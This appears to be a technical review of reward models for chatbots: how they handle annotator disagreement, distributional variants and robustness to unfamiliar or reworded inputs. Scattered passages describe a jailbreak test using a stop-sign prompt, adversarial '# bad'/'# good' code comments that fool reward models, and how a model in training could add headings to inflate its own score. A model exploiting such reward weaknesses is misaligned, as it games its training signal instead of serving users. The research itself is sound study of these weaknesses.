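A defender of ordinary reward models could reply that the model's job is to rank responses. If 60% of users prefer A, always choosing A satisfies more people than any other policy, and the size of the margin makes no difference to best-of-n selection. In reinforcement learning the size does matter, but less as optimization gets stronger. In the goldfish example with β = 1, widening the margin from 0.41 to 1.4 would raise A's share from 60% to 80%. With stronger optimization, at β = 0.1, the correct margin of 0.41 already gives A 98%, so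 getting the margin right does little for the minority.

This reply has some force if the chatbot only has to choose between two answers. But a developer may prefer the chatbot to ask what the user meant, or to follow a consistent rule about refusals, whenever people are likely to disagree. That developer needs to know where the disagreements are.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models as judges, showing them two responses and asking which is better. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the judge named a winner on 73.8% of diverging MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of agreed preferences, compared with 42.6% of agreed ties. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner less often for diverging pairs (57.3%) than for agreed preferences (64.6%), but the rate for strongly diverging pairs was 65.0%. As with the reward models, the judge named a winner less often when annotators agreed on a tie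 than when they disagreed.

When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should have complied with a request or refused it, the judge preferred the compliant response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. On ambiguous requests, responses that covered several interpretations scored an average of 8.48 out of 10, while responses that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. A chatbot that refuses disputed requests or asks for clarification would therefore lose points, even though many people would approve.

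### Weaker correlation where people disagree

Four annotators per pair are too few to measure a split precisely. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 judgments per item. For each of 50 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, people rated 15 responses from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs of responses, which gave 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons.

The researchers compared average human ratings with scores from six reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, four language model judges, and 56 language models. For the 56 language models, the score was the probability the model assigned to each response. All three types of score correlated less with the human averages on items where people disagreed most. The correlation also dropped among responses of similar average quality, and other ways of selecting the items led to the same conclusions.

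Jiang and colleagues interpret this drop as poor calibration on contested items, but part of it results from their method. They measured disagreement about single responses by the entropy of the ratings, which is highest when raters spread their scores evenly over the scale, giving an average near 3. A response with an average of 4.8 needs at least 20 of its 25 raters to give it a 5, so it can't have high entropy. Selecting for disagreement therefore selects responses with similar averages, and correlations shrink when the averages vary less.

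This effect can be large. Suppose a reward model's scores correlate at 0.80 with human averages. On a subset where the human averages vary half as much but the model's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.55, although the model is no worse at scoring any individual response.

Two other features of the study exaggerate the drop or make it harder to interpret. The human averages are less precise on contested responses, because the average of 25 ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 has a standard error of 0.28. The smallest subset also contained only 15 responses (the top 2% of 750). The correlation is more dependable for the largest subset, which contained 120 (the top 16%).

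For pairs, the measure of disagreement was one minus the share of people who chose the more popular response, with each tie counting as half a vote for that response. If 13 people prefer A and 12 prefer B, the disagreement is 0.48. If all 25 say the responses are equally good, it is 0.50, so unanimous indifference ranks as more contested than an almost even split. The "disagreement" subset can therefore include pairs that everyone rated as equally good. A margin of zero has the same ambiguity.

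Padmakumar and colleagues report the size of the errors as well as the correlation, so readers can check the effect of a narrower range. They scored 25 pairs from each of six datasets with a popular open reward model built on DeBERTa-V3, a fairly small language model. The annotators who estimated other people's preferences also sorted the pairs by whether the prompt had one correct answer or several.

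| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Correlation with human estimates | Average error in predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.802 | 0.163 |
| Several correct answers | 106 | 0.572 | 0.263 |
| Distinguishable responses | 124 | 0.640 | 0.244 |
| Paraphrases of each other | 26 | 0.631 | 0.176 |

The correlation fell from 0.802 to 0.572 on prompts with several correct answers. If human preferences varied about half as much on those prompts as on the others, that alone could account for the drop. But a narrower range of preferences can't by itself explain why the average error rose from 16 to 26 percentage points. If people's preferences on these pairs were closer to an even split, a model that moved its predictions toward 0.5 would have made smaller errors, so this model's predictions evidently didn't move far enough.

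The difference in errors also isn't due to unfamiliar data. The reward model was trained on data that included four of the six datasets, and on those four its average error was 0.152 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.252 for prompts with several. The correlations were 0.835 and 0.691, but with only 40 and 66 pairs, that gap could be due to chance. The evidence for larger errors on subjective prompts is firmer than the evidence for a weaker correlation, although it comes from one old reward model and from annotators' guesses about other people.

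The model's average error was smaller on paraphrases than on responses that people could tell apart, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding about agreed ties. Two texts that say nearly the same thing get similar scores, so the model can be right about such a pair without representing anything about human disagreement.

Padmakumar and colleagues then tried to improve the predictions without collecting more human labels. For each training pair, they sampled ten judgments from Llama-3 70B, a larger language model. They turned the votes into a number m, which is 1 if all ten agree and 0 if they split evenly, and changed the training loss to

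−log sigmoid(score of chosen response − score of rejected response − m)

This change pushes the scores further apart when the simulated voters agree and doesn't alter the loss for evenly split pairs. On prompts with several correct answers, the correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626 and the average error fell from 0.263 to 0.234. Results for prompts with one correct answer hardly changed. The method closed about a quarter of the gap in error between the two types of prompt. It assumes that a language model's votes are divided where people's votes are, and the researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this is mixed.

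### The 70% ceiling on subjective requests

Jia and colleagues tested seven reward models on subjective votes about creative and everyday requests. The models' accuracy ranged from 59.0% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2, which mostly rewards correctness, but only from 60.0% to 68.7% on the subjective votes. Two of the models were almost 13 points apart on RewardBench 2 but within 0.2 points of each other on the subjective votes. Higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 thus came with little improvement on the subjective votes. Jia and colleagues also cite other work that found that neither larger models nor more data helped on such votes.

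They conclude that there is a ceiling of about 70% and link it to earlier findings that human annotators agree with each other 70% to 80% of the time. They also suggest that subjective preferences typically split about 70:30.

Split preferences do limit how accurately a model can predict individual votes. If every pair divided people 70:30, no model could match more than 70% of the votes. But two random annotators would then agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), well below the agreement rate that Jia and colleagues cite.

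If two people agree on 70% of pairs, the highest share of votes a model could match is between 70% and 82%. The ceiling is 82% if every pair splits voters about 82:18, and 70% if 40% of pairs are unanimous and the rest are evenly split. With 80% agreement, the ceiling is between 80% and 89%. The best reward model's 68.7% is below both ranges, though only slightly below the first, so some of its errors may be on questions where people largely agree. These agreement rates come from other datasets, so they are only a rough guide to the votes here. Asking several people to vote on each test pair would measure the ceiling directly.

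A further experiment by Jia and colleagues suggests that an annotator's choice depends largely on what they were looking for. For each pair, they had GPT-4o write one set of criteria favouring each response. Given the criteria for the response that the original voter chose, GPT-4.1 picked that response 95.7% of the time. Given the criteria for the response that the voter rejected, it picked the rejected response 89.3% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 95.1% and 83.3%.

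High accuracy is unsurprising here, since GPT-4o wrote the criteria to fit the responses. Jia and colleagues attribute the drop to a bias toward the crowd's preferences that persists even when the instructions call for something else. A 4-billion-parameter model they trained on such criteria scored 97.0% and 97.5% in the two directions, which suggests that the drop wasn't just due to poorer-fitting criteria for the rejected responses. An ordinary reward model receives no criteria, so its one score for each response has to serve all annotators, even when they disagree because they want different things.

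## Training a reward model to predict the spread of ratings

A distributional reward model predicts a spread of human ratings for each response instead of a single score. Several teams have built one, but they mean different things by "spread", and some trained their models on labels that can't reveal it.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

The developers of a chatbot that helps students apply to college might ask users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. If most users are well off and would rather see something else, the reward model learns to give this information a low score, even though it matters a great deal to the students who need it.

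*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses this example to introduce hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. In the example, it is the user's income. It can also be the annotator's identity, a passing mood, or the criterion the annotator had in mind.

They proved that Bradley–Terry training combines these influences by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average share of the vote against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a separate score for every response. One of their examples has three responses:

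| Response | Value to people | Average value | Votes against the other two | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60% of people, 0 to the rest | 6 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 3 to 90% of people, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% |

A has the highest average value and wins both of its votes, but B has the highest Borda count. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these votes puts B ahead of A by about 0.15. The model then predicts that 54% of people prefer B, when 60% prefer A. Without the comparisons involving C, the same training would have put A ahead by 0.41. The margin on a contested pair can therefore depend on which other responses are in the dataset.

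Borda count also rewards dishonest voting. If everyone who prefers A voted for C over B, B's average share would fall to 35% and A would come first.

Choices don't show how strongly people prefer one response to another, so a different algorithm wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose one response is worth 0 to everyone. Another is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, so it is better on average. If it were worth 1 and −3 instead, it would be worse on average, but people would still split 50:50 between the two responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this pair of cases to prove that no method can always recover average value from comparisons. Ordinary training does rank responses by average value when the hidden influences act as random noise with the same distribution for every response.

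Training a reward model to follow average value would help the low-income students, but it isn't clearly the right choice. As the paper acknowledges, catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Predicting a distribution from choices

Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives the network two outputs for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

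Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A second version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values, so it doesn't have to assume a bell curve. In both versions, the researchers intend the spread to capture aleatoric uncertainty.

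The test used a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. At first the models could infer the criterion from the prompt, because most of the prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to elicit bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. Helpfulness and harmlessness do conflict in practice, but GPT-3.5 produced some of the labels that created the conflict in this test.

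r² is the share of the variation in value that the text of the responses explains. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 on the two combined. The ten-value model showed the same pattern, with values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

They then tried using the spread to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful article a higher mean than a refusal, but also a higher variance. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of their predicted values, instead of the mean, ranked the refusal above the article.

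Across all the jailbreak prompts, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. The ten-value model did so 32.1% of the time when ranking by the mean and 13.4% when ranking by the 1st percentile. It was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

This kind of caution suits jailbreaks, but it would make the Pell Grant problem worse. Suppose including the information is worth 10 to the 20% of students with low incomes and −1 to everyone else, while leaving it out is worth 0. Including it is better on average, at 1.2, but its 1st percentile is −1, so a cautious ranking would favor leaving it out. The predicted spread shows that people differ, but developers still have to decide whose loss matters more.

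### Why choices alone can't fix the spread

Suppose the difference between two responses' scores has a mean of 1 and a spread (standard deviation) of 2. The predicted preference is Φ(1/2), or 69%. With a mean of 2 and a spread of 4, it is Φ(2/4), which is also 69%. Collecting more choices would make the 69% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show which mean and spread are right.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove in general that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same positive number leaves all predicted preferences unchanged. They credit earlier work, including *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), with raising the problem.

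A single multiplier for the whole dataset would be harmless because it would only change the units. But annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier can differ between prompts. Choices alone therefore can't show that people's ratings vary more on one prompt than on another.

More responses per prompt would help. Once the zero point and scale are fixed, n responses give n(n − 1)/2 vote shares to fit and leave 2n − 2 unknown means and spreads. Two responses give one vote share for two unknowns. At least four responses are needed to have as many vote shares as unknowns, six of each, and all six pairs need many votes. Most preference datasets have two responses per prompt, so the predicted spreads depend heavily on how the network generalizes from one prompt to another.

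Fang and colleagues found signs of this problem in practice. They trained a mean-and-variance model on the share of annotators who chose each response. Its predicted means and spreads were strongly correlated, and it was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model.

### Using the strength of preferences

Zhang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model on graded labels from every annotator. It works as follows:

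1. The network outputs a mean and a variance for each response.
2. The difference between two responses follows a bell curve centred on μ_A − μ_B, with variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.
3. The correlation ρ allows for similar responses, since someone who likes one will probably like the other. It equals the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant between 0 and 1. The model uses ρ only in training.
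4. Fixed cut-offs turn differences into labels. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. The area under the curve in each region is the predicted share of annotators who give that label.
5. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the annotators' labels and the predicted shares, so a dissenting label counts as much as any other.

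The cut-offs give the model a fixed scale. Here are the predictions for the two descriptions that both implied a 69% preference:

| Label | Mean 1, spread 2 | Mean 2, spread 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 40% | 55% |
| A slightly better | 20% | 10% |
| Tie | 17% | 9% |
| B slightly better | 12% | 8% |
| B significantly better | 11% | 19% |

If three annotators significantly prefer A and one significantly prefers B, the wider curve fits better, with a KL divergence of 0.30 instead of 0.68. If two slightly prefer A, one slightly prefers B and one calls it a tie, the narrower curve fits better (0.74 instead of 1.38). But the labels constrain only the combined spread of the two responses, so they don't show whether people differ about A, B or both.

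Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier on the 1-to-5 ratings in HelpSteer2. It predicts the share of annotators who will give each rating, again by minimizing the KL divergence. They measure divisiveness by multiplying the predicted probability of a 1 by the predicted probability of a 5.

This measure distinguishes two cases that would get the same single score. If everyone rates a response 3, the product is 0. If half rate it 1 and half rate it 5, the average is still 3, but the product is 0.25, the highest possible value. However, the product is also 0 when half the ratings are 2 and half are 4.

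For the mean-and-variance models, a pair counted as more divisive if the means were close and the spreads were large. These were the results on held-out pairs, where AUROC again measures how well a model separates strongly diverging pairs from agreed ones:

| Model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance, choices only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
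| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The graded mean-and-variance model was as accurate as the best single-score models and, unlike them, beat chance as a detector. On HelpSteer2, though, its advantage over the version trained on choices was only 0.009, well within the margin of error.

Even the classifier is a weak detector. It ranks a randomly chosen agreed pair as more divisive than a strongly diverging one 35% of the time. Strongly diverging pairs make up 15% of HelpSteer2. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width for these pairs and for all the others, and the top 10% of pairs are flagged, about 30% of the flagged pairs would be strongly diverging. Four-fifths of all strongly diverging pairs would go unflagged.

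That could still be good enough to choose items for people to review. The researchers ran the classifier on WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge, and read the 50 prompts it ranked most divisive. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the compliant response every time. Eight of the 50 were underspecified. It isn't clear how much the ranking helped, however, because there was no random sample of 50 prompts for comparison.

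### Anchoring each response

Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding labels for individual responses. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, one for whether it meets a low standard and one for whether it meets a high standard. Together they amount to a rating of bad, normal or good.

Two bars are enough to solve for the mean and the spread. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1, and 84% of judgments place a response above the low bar and 50% above the high bar. The low bar is then one standard deviation below the mean and the high bar is at the mean, so the mean is 1 and the spread is 2. If the shares were 77% and 60%, the mean would be about 2 and the spread about 4. Comparisons with other responses couldn't distinguish these cases if every response's mean and spread had doubled.

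The researchers tested the method on four datasets with several judgments per comparison, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They report that it was more accurate and better calibrated than ordinary reward models and plain mean-and-variance models. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% for the ordinary model to 80.4% with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model. On another benchmark, PPE-P, the anchored model scored lower than the ordinary one, at 58.2% compared with 59.3%.

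The anchor labels in these experiments came from language models or an existing reward model, not from people. Labels from a strong outside judge add information about quality, which could raise accuracy whether or not the predicted spread is right. The main comparison doesn't include an ordinary reward model trained with the same extra labels.

The other problem is that the learned spread may partly reflect how hard it is to predict the judge's score from the text, rather than how much people disagree. The proof assumes that anchor labels vary in the same way as the human opinions behind the choices, but the experiments derived both labels from a single score for each response. A response that scores 1.2 therefore clears a bar at 1 every time, even if half of all people would put it below.

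Anchors weakened the correlation between means and spreads, and in simulations the method recovered both correctly. Neither result shows that the spread is wide on responses people disagree about. Fang and colleagues mention human annotators as a possible source of anchors, and several human labels per response would fit the proof much better.

### Two other models that predict a spread

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) introduced URM, which predicts a mean and a spread for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. Lou, Yan and colleagues intend the spread to capture variation in human preferences, both between people and within one person over time. URM learns from the numerical ratings in HelpSteer2, which, unlike choices between responses, have a fixed scale.

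The public version of HelpSteer2, which leaves out the high-disagreement items, originally contained only combined ratings. A model trained on combined ratings can learn how much those ratings vary among similar responses, but not how much individual raters differ about one response. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and their errors are independent, averages of four ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.5.

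Lou and colleagues compared two ways to train URM. Maximum likelihood adjusts the bell curve to make the ratings as probable as possible, so it can learn a spread. The other method draws a random score from the curve and penalizes its squared distance from the rating. On average, that penalty is

(mean − rating)² + spread²

which is always lowest when the spread is zero. In practice, the spread shrank to about 0.01. Yet this version did better on RewardBench, with 92.9% against 91.7% from one starting model and 89.9% against 87.6% from another. The version with almost no spread was more accurate, so a good benchmark score says nothing about whether a model's spread is right.

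Lou and colleagues used the maximum-likelihood version in their tests of uncertainty. It predicted wider spreads for arithmetic than for familiar prompts. One of their arithmetic examples correctly gives 1,426,892 as the answer to 233 × 6,124, so careful annotators would have little to disagree about. The wide spread therefore seems to reflect the model's uncertainty about arithmetic more than variation in human preferences. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to distinguish, and they didn't test URM against disagreement between annotators.

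*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposed PURM, a model that needs only one choice per pair. It also predicts a mean and a spread, then averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the resulting bell curve. The Bradley–Terry formula has a fixed scale, so doubling every mean and spread changes the predictions, but different combinations of mean and spread can still fit the same vote. For example, a mean difference of 1 with no spread predicts a 73% preference, and so does a mean difference of 2 with a spread of about 2.8.

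Sun and colleagues measure uncertainty by the average overlap between a response's bell curve and the curves of many other responses, including responses to other prompts. Two identical curves have an overlap of 1, and two curves each with a spread of 1 and means 2 apart have an overlap of 0.61. They don't use the spread itself, because how much it matters depends on how far apart the means are.

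Two responses' curves can overlap heavily even when raters agree. If everyone finds a response mediocre, its curve can overlap with those of many other mediocre responses. Overlap between responses to different prompts is even harder to interpret, because their scores aren't comparable.

Sun and colleagues imitated inconsistent labels by reversing a growing share of the choices in the training data. PURM's uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the majority. This is the right pattern, but an ordinary reward model could produce something similar, because its margins also shrink toward zero as the labels approach an even split, and curves with closer means overlap more even if their spreads stay the same. PURM scored 84.2% on RewardBench, compared with 82.9% for an ordinary reward model. As with URM, neither test compared PURM's uncertainty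 with disagreement between real annotators.

### Choosing which labels to collect

Developers who want to predict disagreement have to plan for it before they collect labels, since each kind of label leaves different questions open:

| Labels | What a model can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One choice per pair | Which response people tend to prefer, judging from similar pairs | How people split on a particular pair |
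| Several choices per pair | How people split on each pair | How strongly they feel |
| Several graded choices per pair | The split and the combined spread of the pair | Which of the two responses people differ about |
| Several ratings per response | The mean and the spread for each response | Whether people differ in their opinions or in how they use the scale |

The last uncertainty matters because some people rate everything generously. If one person rates two responses 5 and 4 and another rates them 3 and 2, both prefer the first response, but a model trained on the ratings will still learn a spread for each response. Recording who gave each rating lets developers correct for this. It also lets them give the reward model information about the user, such as their demographic group, and train it to predict that user's preferences. The context is then no longer hidden, but this approach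 requires information about the user. Fang and colleagues cite several such methods, including one by Kim and Kim from 2026.

A developer who can collect 40,000 labels could label 40,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs four times. Labelling each pair once covers more kinds of prompt and is the better choice if the reward model only has to rank responses. Graded labels from several people are worth the loss of coverage if the developer wants to treat contested requests differently from others.

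Testing also needs more annotators per response than training does. If ratings follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from four ratings is typically off by about 40%, and one estimated from 25 ratings by about 14%. Four ratings per response are enough for training, because the errors average out over thousands of responses. Testing the predicted spread for a particular response takes closer to 25.

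A developer who already has a large dataset with one choice per pair of responses could keep it and have several people rate a sample of the responses as bad, normal or good. These ratings would supply the anchors that Fang and colleagues' proof requires. In their experiments, using only half of the anchor labels reduced accuracy very little.

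## Testing scores on inputs far from the training data

People can only label responses they have read. A reward model also scores out-of-distribution inputs, which are prompts or responses unlike those in its training data. The score itself does not show that the input was unfamiliar.

### Why every input gets a score

A reward model turns text into a few thousand numbers, called features. Its last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to produce the score. Any text produces features, including Welsh poetry and random characters, so any text gets a score.

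Real features rarely have simple meanings, but suppose one of them counts tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process, and has a weight of 0.002. In the training data, the two responses typically differ by 50 tokens, and people choose the longer one 52% of the time. The model predicts this correctly, because 50 × 0.002 gives a margin of 0.1, which corresponds to 52%. If one response is 1,000 tokens longer than the other, the margin is 2.0, and the model predicts that 88% of people will prefer the longer response. But no annotator compared two such responses, and most people might find the long one tedious.

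Suppose also that no training response is longer than 400 tokens. A second reward model could add 0.002 per token up to 400 tokens and nothing after that. Both models would make the same predictions on every training pair and so have the same training loss, which means the human comparisons give no reason to choose between them. But given a 400-token response and a 1,400-token response, the second model would predict a 50% chance that the longer one is preferred, while the first would predict 88%.

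Each weight in the reward model's last layer multiplies one feature of a response. During training, each label changes that weight in proportion to the difference between the two responses on that feature. If a feature has the same value in both responses of every pair, its weight doesn't change unless the developers also shrink all the weights. A feature that is active only for Welsh text is zero throughout an English dataset, so its weight keeps roughly the value it had before training.

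*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) showed in small simulated environments that a learned reward function can fail when used to train new agents. One environment had two rooms joined by a doorway, and an agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The researchers trained a reward network on comparisons generated from the true reward. The agent that collected the data rarely went outside, so the network had little information about the outside room and mistakenly gave some places there high rewards. The researchers then froze the network and used it to train new agents from scratch. Some did much better than the original agent, but almost as many earned close to nothing.

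McKinney and colleagues also tested a simulated running robot. Giving the original agent more practice improved its performance, but new agents trained on the resulting reward network did worse. The researchers suggest that the skilled agent produced too few examples of bad running for the network to learn from. A dataset of polished chatbot answers could similarly contain too few bad answers. Still, these environments are far simpler than language, and the results don't show how often a reward model for text will make this kind of error.

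### A theorem about distant inputs

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a common type of classifier becomes more confident far from its training data. The classifier is a network of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and its outputs are linear within each region.

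Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, where the gap between the scores for two classes grows steadily. If the gap grows from 1 to 5 to 10, the probability of the leading class rises from 73% to 99.3% to 99.995%. This happens in almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical slopes. Rescaling the classifier's outputs afterwards doesn't prevent this rise in confidence.

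Some classifiers avoid this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues also considered radial basis function networks, whose features approach zero as an input moves away from the training examples. Far from the data, these networks give every class nearly the same probability.

A reward model made only of ReLU layers would have a similar problem. As an input moved farther from the training data in most directions, its score would rise or fall without limit, and the gap between its score and a familiar input's would grow without limit too. But real reward models don't meet the theorem's conditions. Text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it can't be scaled up indefinitely. The paper notes that images have the same limitation because pixel values have a fixed range. Reward models are also usually transformers, which typically rescale their internal state to a standard size before the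 last layer. This limits how high a score can go, but may still allow a margin of 5 or 10.

The theorem is therefore a good reason not to assume that a reward model becomes less confident on unfamiliar text, but it doesn't predict what any particular model will do.

The paper's remedy was to add noise images to the training data and train the classifier to give every class the same probability on them. A reward model could similarly be trained to give unfamiliar pairs a margin of zero. That is harder to justify for text, since one response in an unfamiliar pair, such as two Welsh poems, may be clearly better.

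### Accuracy and confidence

There are three kinds of shift to test, and each needs different labels:

- The topic or language may be new. People who know it have to label new pairs.
- Someone may have reworded or reformatted a familiar response. The old labels mostly still apply, because the content is the same.
- A search may have found the response because it scores highly. People have to compare it with an ordinary answer.

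In each case, accuracy and calibration can change separately, so a test should measure both.

Sun and colleagues report both accuracy and average log loss, the quantity that training minimizes. On Chat Hard, a part of RewardBench with subtle differences between responses, their ordinary reward model was 48.8% accurate and had a loss of 1.040, worse than the 0.693 it would have had by always predicting 50%. At this accuracy, the model would have this loss if it were about 85% confident in every choice. Its average confidence could be lower if its confidence varied, but it was clearly too confident.

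Log loss is harder to interpret when accuracy is high. The same model was about 94% accurate on both ordinary chat and reasoning problems, but its loss was 0.179 on chat and 0.382 on reasoning. At that accuracy, the reasoning loss could come from a model that is always 72% confident, which is too cautious, or from one that is always 99.8% confident, which is too confident. A study should therefore also report average confidence.

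### New topics and languages

Sun and colleagues tested their distributional model, PURM, on two mathematics datasets and one each for law, Chinese and Japanese. Its uncertainty was higher on all five than on ordinary chat, as intended. However, they measured uncertainty by the overlap between predicted curves, which would also be high for a dataset of equally good answers, even on a subject that the training data covered well. The test also didn't compare the model's preferences with those of lawyers or Japanese readers.

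Translating labelled responses requires no new labels if the better response is still better in translation. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested translation and nine other changes on 26 reward models. For each pair of responses, they recorded the probability the model gave the better response before and after the change. They calculated an effect size by dividing the average fall in this probability by the standard deviation of the falls.

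To test whether a result could be chance, the researchers randomly reversed the signs of the individual falls many times and counted how often the result was at least as large as the real one. Translating the responses in the chat pairs caused a statistically significant fall in 22 of the 26 models, with effect sizes from 0.14 to 0.74.

These numbers are effect sizes, which measure how consistent the fall in probability is, not how large it is. An average fall of 5 percentage points with a standard deviation of 10 has an effect size of 0.5, and so does an average fall of 1 point with a standard deviation of 2.

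Zang and colleagues treat lower confidence as a vulnerability, but lower confidence about Japanese responses is appropriate for a model that knows little Japanese. Their measure also can't distinguish hesitation from a confident mistake. Suppose two models each give the better response a probability of 0.9 in ten pairs. After translation, the first gives it 0.82 every time. The second still gives it 0.9 in nine pairs but 0.1 in the tenth, where it strongly prefers the worse response. Both average 0.82, even though only the first model has become less confident.

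The test is also one-sided, so it doesn't detect rises in confidence. When the researchers rewrote responses with headings and lists, a Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 had an effect size of −0.49, which means its confidence in the better response rose. The model passes the test even though this rise could be excess confidence.

### Rewording and reformatting

Most of the other changes tested in *Reward Auditor* did not change the language of the text. Replacing key words in the responses with synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 of the 26 models. Typing errors in the prompt did so for 11 models, and extra spaces around punctuation for only 3. The falls were generally smaller for mathematics and code than for chat and safety. A synonym can slightly change the meaning of a response, so some loss of confidence may be reasonable.

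In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) instead measured the accuracy of ten leading reward models after applying 28 changes to response pairs from RewardBench. Most of the changes affected both responses equally, so the better one should have stayed better.

One model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, appears in both studies:

| Change | Accuracy before and after (*reWordBench*) | Effect size of the fall in confidence (*Reward Auditor*) |
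|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 91% → 92% | −0.10 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 0.15 |
| Random username | 92% → 90% | 0.17 |
| Random web link | 92% → 89% | 0.21 |
| Typing errors | 91% → 85% | 0.23 |
| Paraphrases (*reWordBench*) or synonyms (*Reward Auditor*) | 91% → 75% | 0.44 |

The changes that reduced accuracy the most also reduced confidence the most consistently. This comparison is rough, because the studies used different pairs and *Reward Auditor* applied every change except the last to the prompt alone. But it suggests that part of the drop in confidence that *Reward Auditor* found comes from new mistakes.

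Some of the other changes in *reWordBench* were deliberately misleading. One added the comment "# bad" after every line of the better program and "# good" after every line of the worse one, which cut the same Skywork model's accuracy from 93% to 22%. Adding "# bad" to every line of both programs should make no difference, but it raised another model's accuracy from 70% to 91%.

One result also casts doubt on the original benchmark. In the mathematics pairs, the correct answer was always in a box and the wrong answer always came after the heading "# Answer". When the researchers swapped the two formats, the Skywork model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%, so part of its original accuracy apparently depended on the format.

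None of these figures measures the models' confidence. If a model scores the worse program higher, the error counts the same whether the margin is 0.1 or 5.

Wu and colleagues also found that raw scores could change a lot even when the ranking didn't. This is harmless if both scores move by the same amount, because the margin between them stays the same. But a language model in training can reformat its own answer without reformatting the alternative. If headings add 2 points to any response, an answer with headings will score 2 points higher than the same answer without them, and the reward model will predict that 88% of people prefer the version with headings.

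To reduce this sensitivity, Wu and colleagues penalized the squared difference between a response's score and its paraphrase's score. On Chat Hard, the changes lowered an ordinary model's accuracy from 70.6% to 54.1%, but the new model's only from 66.4% to 57.7%. When the researchers used each model to choose the best of 64 responses, a language model judge usually preferred the new model's choices, in up to 59% of comparisons.

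### Scoring every one-word answer

Rewording tests only the changes a researcher thinks of. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token response to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored its entire vocabulary, which has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

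Two models from the same developer scored words differently. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, at 4.56, and gave 4.22 to "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012 for the realization that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own. The one built on Llama preferred "freedom". The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words about violence, while the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. The Llama model also scored "homosexuals" below "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of the training data, but they couldn't confirm this because developers document their data poorly.

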